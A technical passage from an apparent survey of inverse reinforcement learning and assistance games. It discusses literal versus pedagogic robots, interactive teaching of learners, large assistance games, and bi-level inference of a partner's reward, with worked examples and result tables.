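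Suppose doors A and C are open, H1 and H2 are equally probable, β is 2 and κ is 1. Under H2, a literal person chooses C with probability 0.5. A pedagogic person chooses it with probability 0.71, because it helps the robot to rule out H1. Under H1, teaching lowers the probability of C from 0.119 to 0.053. After a walk through C, a literal robot gives H2 a probability of 0.81 and a pedagogic robot gives it 0.93. The next table shows the geometric mean of the probability that each robot gives the true hypothesis after one walk.

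| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.547 | 0.619 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.518 | 0.648 |

The pedagogic robot does best when the person is teaching and worst when they aren't. Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every game with a shared payoff, apart from possible ties. A pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot help either. So misreading a literal person as a teacher is at least as harmful as the opposite mistake.

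They also tested both robots on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people for a 2016 paper. The people moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour either was safe or carried a penalty of 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a second person would learn from their route, and also earned that person's points. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours or to loop over safe tiles.

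As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, though not significantly. In simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so its problem with real people was its model of how they teach.

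Part of the explanation is that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

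Giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model of people, which predicted their moves much better, did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan argue that a better predictor can even lead to worse inferences, and give an example with two hypotheses, three behaviours and nine observations. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true hypotheses a joint probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27. (They print 8/81 for the second figure, but their own tables give 4/27.)

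The example relies on a poor prior, which treats the two hypotheses as equally probable even though six of the nine cases come from the second. With a prior that matches these proportions, the better predictor also gives the better inferences, by 0.148 to 0.128. The example therefore doesn't show that accurate models of people are harmful in themselves, but its warning still applies in practice because designers rarely know the right prior.

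These results favour a literal robot when the designer doesn't know whether people will teach. The evidence from people is limited to eight reward functions and one type of task, and it measures only whether the robot's best guess was right.

### Teachers who watch the learner

A teacher can do more if it sees what the learner has already understood. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a teacher who observes the learner's current policy before each demonstration. The learner uses a maximum-entropy method with a list of reward weights λ. When the reward is linear in its features, the learner updates the weights after each demonstration by

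λ_new = λ − η × (expected features of its own policy − features of the demonstration),

where η sets the size of the step. If the demonstration visits more grass than the learner's policy would, for example, the weight on grass goes up.

An "omniscient" teacher knows this rule and the learner's current weights. It picks the starting state and route that bring the weights closest to a target that would make the learner behave well, but every demonstration must come from the teacher's own optimal policy. If suitable demonstrations are always available, the number needed to bring the weights within ε of the target grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). A second teacher, which has only a noisy estimate of the learner's policy, performed almost as well in a driving simulation. Both taught much faster than a teacher that picked demonstrations at random.

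The learner in this work treats each demonstration as ordinary behaviour, but the teacher's choice of demonstration is also evidence. If a driving instructor watches a student and then starts the next lesson beside a parking space, the student can infer that their parking needs work. The probability of the starting state, P(s₁ | r, learner's policy), then depends on the reward function, so it no longer cancels in Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner could use this information, but would again need a correct model of the teacher.

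### Larger assistance games

Researchers now often call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and similar games "assistance games". Fern and colleagues studied an earlier version, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, which treats the person as part of the environment. The assistant can then use an ordinary likelihood, but the model gives the person no incentive to teach.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer discrete reward parameters and used simple grids with unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters. To solve it, the paper builds on models of human behaviour and on methods for large games and for training agents to collaborate.

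With this many possible goals, the assistant cannot list them all. If every goal were equally probable, identifying the right one would take about 1,329 yes-or-no answers, even from a person who never made a mistake. The assistant therefore needs a prior that relates similar goals, so that one action by the person can change the probability of many goals at once, and it has to start helping while it is still uncertain about most of the details.

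### Partners with different rewards

A partner's goals may also differ from the learner's. A driver and a pedestrian at a crossing both want to avoid a collision, but each would like to go first. If the learner commits to a policy that the partner sees, the learner can infer the partner's reward with the same Bayesian formula. Only the planning changes, because the learner now chooses the commitment that is best for itself.

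Without a visible commitment, there may again be several solutions. Suppose a car and a pedestrian each get 1 for going first, 0.5 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait and −10 for a collision. The pedestrian should then do the opposite of what the car does. A pedestrian who waits may expect the car to go, so waiting does not show that they are in no hurry.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, study this case with a method that has two levels. The learner can observe its own rewards but not the partner's. Let θ_l and θ_e be the parameters of the learner's and the partner's reward models. For a given θ_l, the lower level finds the partner parameters that minimise

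−Σ ln π_{θ_l,θ_e}(a | s) + (λ/2)‖θ_e‖²,

where a now stands for both agents' actions and the sum runs over the observed steps. This is maximum likelihood with a penalty on large parameters. The upper level then adjusts θ_l so that the resulting joint policy earns the learner as much of its true reward as possible. The learner models its own reward as well, although it can observe it, so that both halves of the joint policy come from the same game.

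Each adjustment at the upper level changes the best answer at the lower level, and computing this effect exactly is slow. Mao and colleagues estimate it by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one. They calculate that, for episodes of length H, this reduces the computation per adjustment from order H² to order H.

The paper proves that after K rounds, the average squared gradient of the upper-level objective is at most of order 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. A small gradient means that small changes to θ_l would barely improve the objective, but the learner may still have the wrong reward function for its partner or a policy that is far from the best. In a corollary for linear models of the partner's reward, the difference in the partner's total reward under the learned and true policies shrinks like K^(−1/4). The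 proof of this corollary assumes a link between the gradient and the partner's observed behaviour that the paper does not derive.

The joint policy is also a questionable model of two agents with different aims. The paper's appendix adds the two agents' reward functions and applies a maximum-entropy formula to the sum. This avoids choosing between equilibria, but it treats the agents as a team. If their rewards were exact opposites, the sum would be zero and the formula would predict that both act at random.

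The four experiments used simulated partners. In the first, two agents tried to keep an adversary away from a landmark. In the second, two units, the learner and its partner, fought a stronger enemy in the game StarCraft II. In the third, a robot and a person shared a crosswalk. The fourth involved an attacker and a defender on a computer network. The table gives the learner's average total reward.

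| Task | Both rewards known | Mao and colleagues | Method that assumes a shared reward | Method without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft II | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Crosswalk | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

The new method came within 5 per cent of the result with known rewards in every task. Kleine Büning and colleagues' method, which assumes a shared reward, matched it only in StarCraft II, where that assumption is true. In the landmark scores, however, two methods beat the one that knew both rewards, which was meant to be an upper limit. This can happen because Mao and colleagues calculated both agents' policies from the learned rewards, so a method that infers the adversary's reward wrongly may face a weaker adversary. The scores therefore do not measure how well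 each learner would do against the true partner.

The method also returns only the peak of a posterior for the partner's reward function, with the penalty acting as a Gaussian prior. If a robot in the three-door room always opened A and B, and the model had a separate parameter for each door, the penalty would set C's estimated value to zero. A full posterior with the same prior would also be centred on zero, but its width would show that the robot had no information about C. From the peak alone, the robot cannot distinguish a door it has found to be worthless from one it has never tested, so it has no reason to test C.
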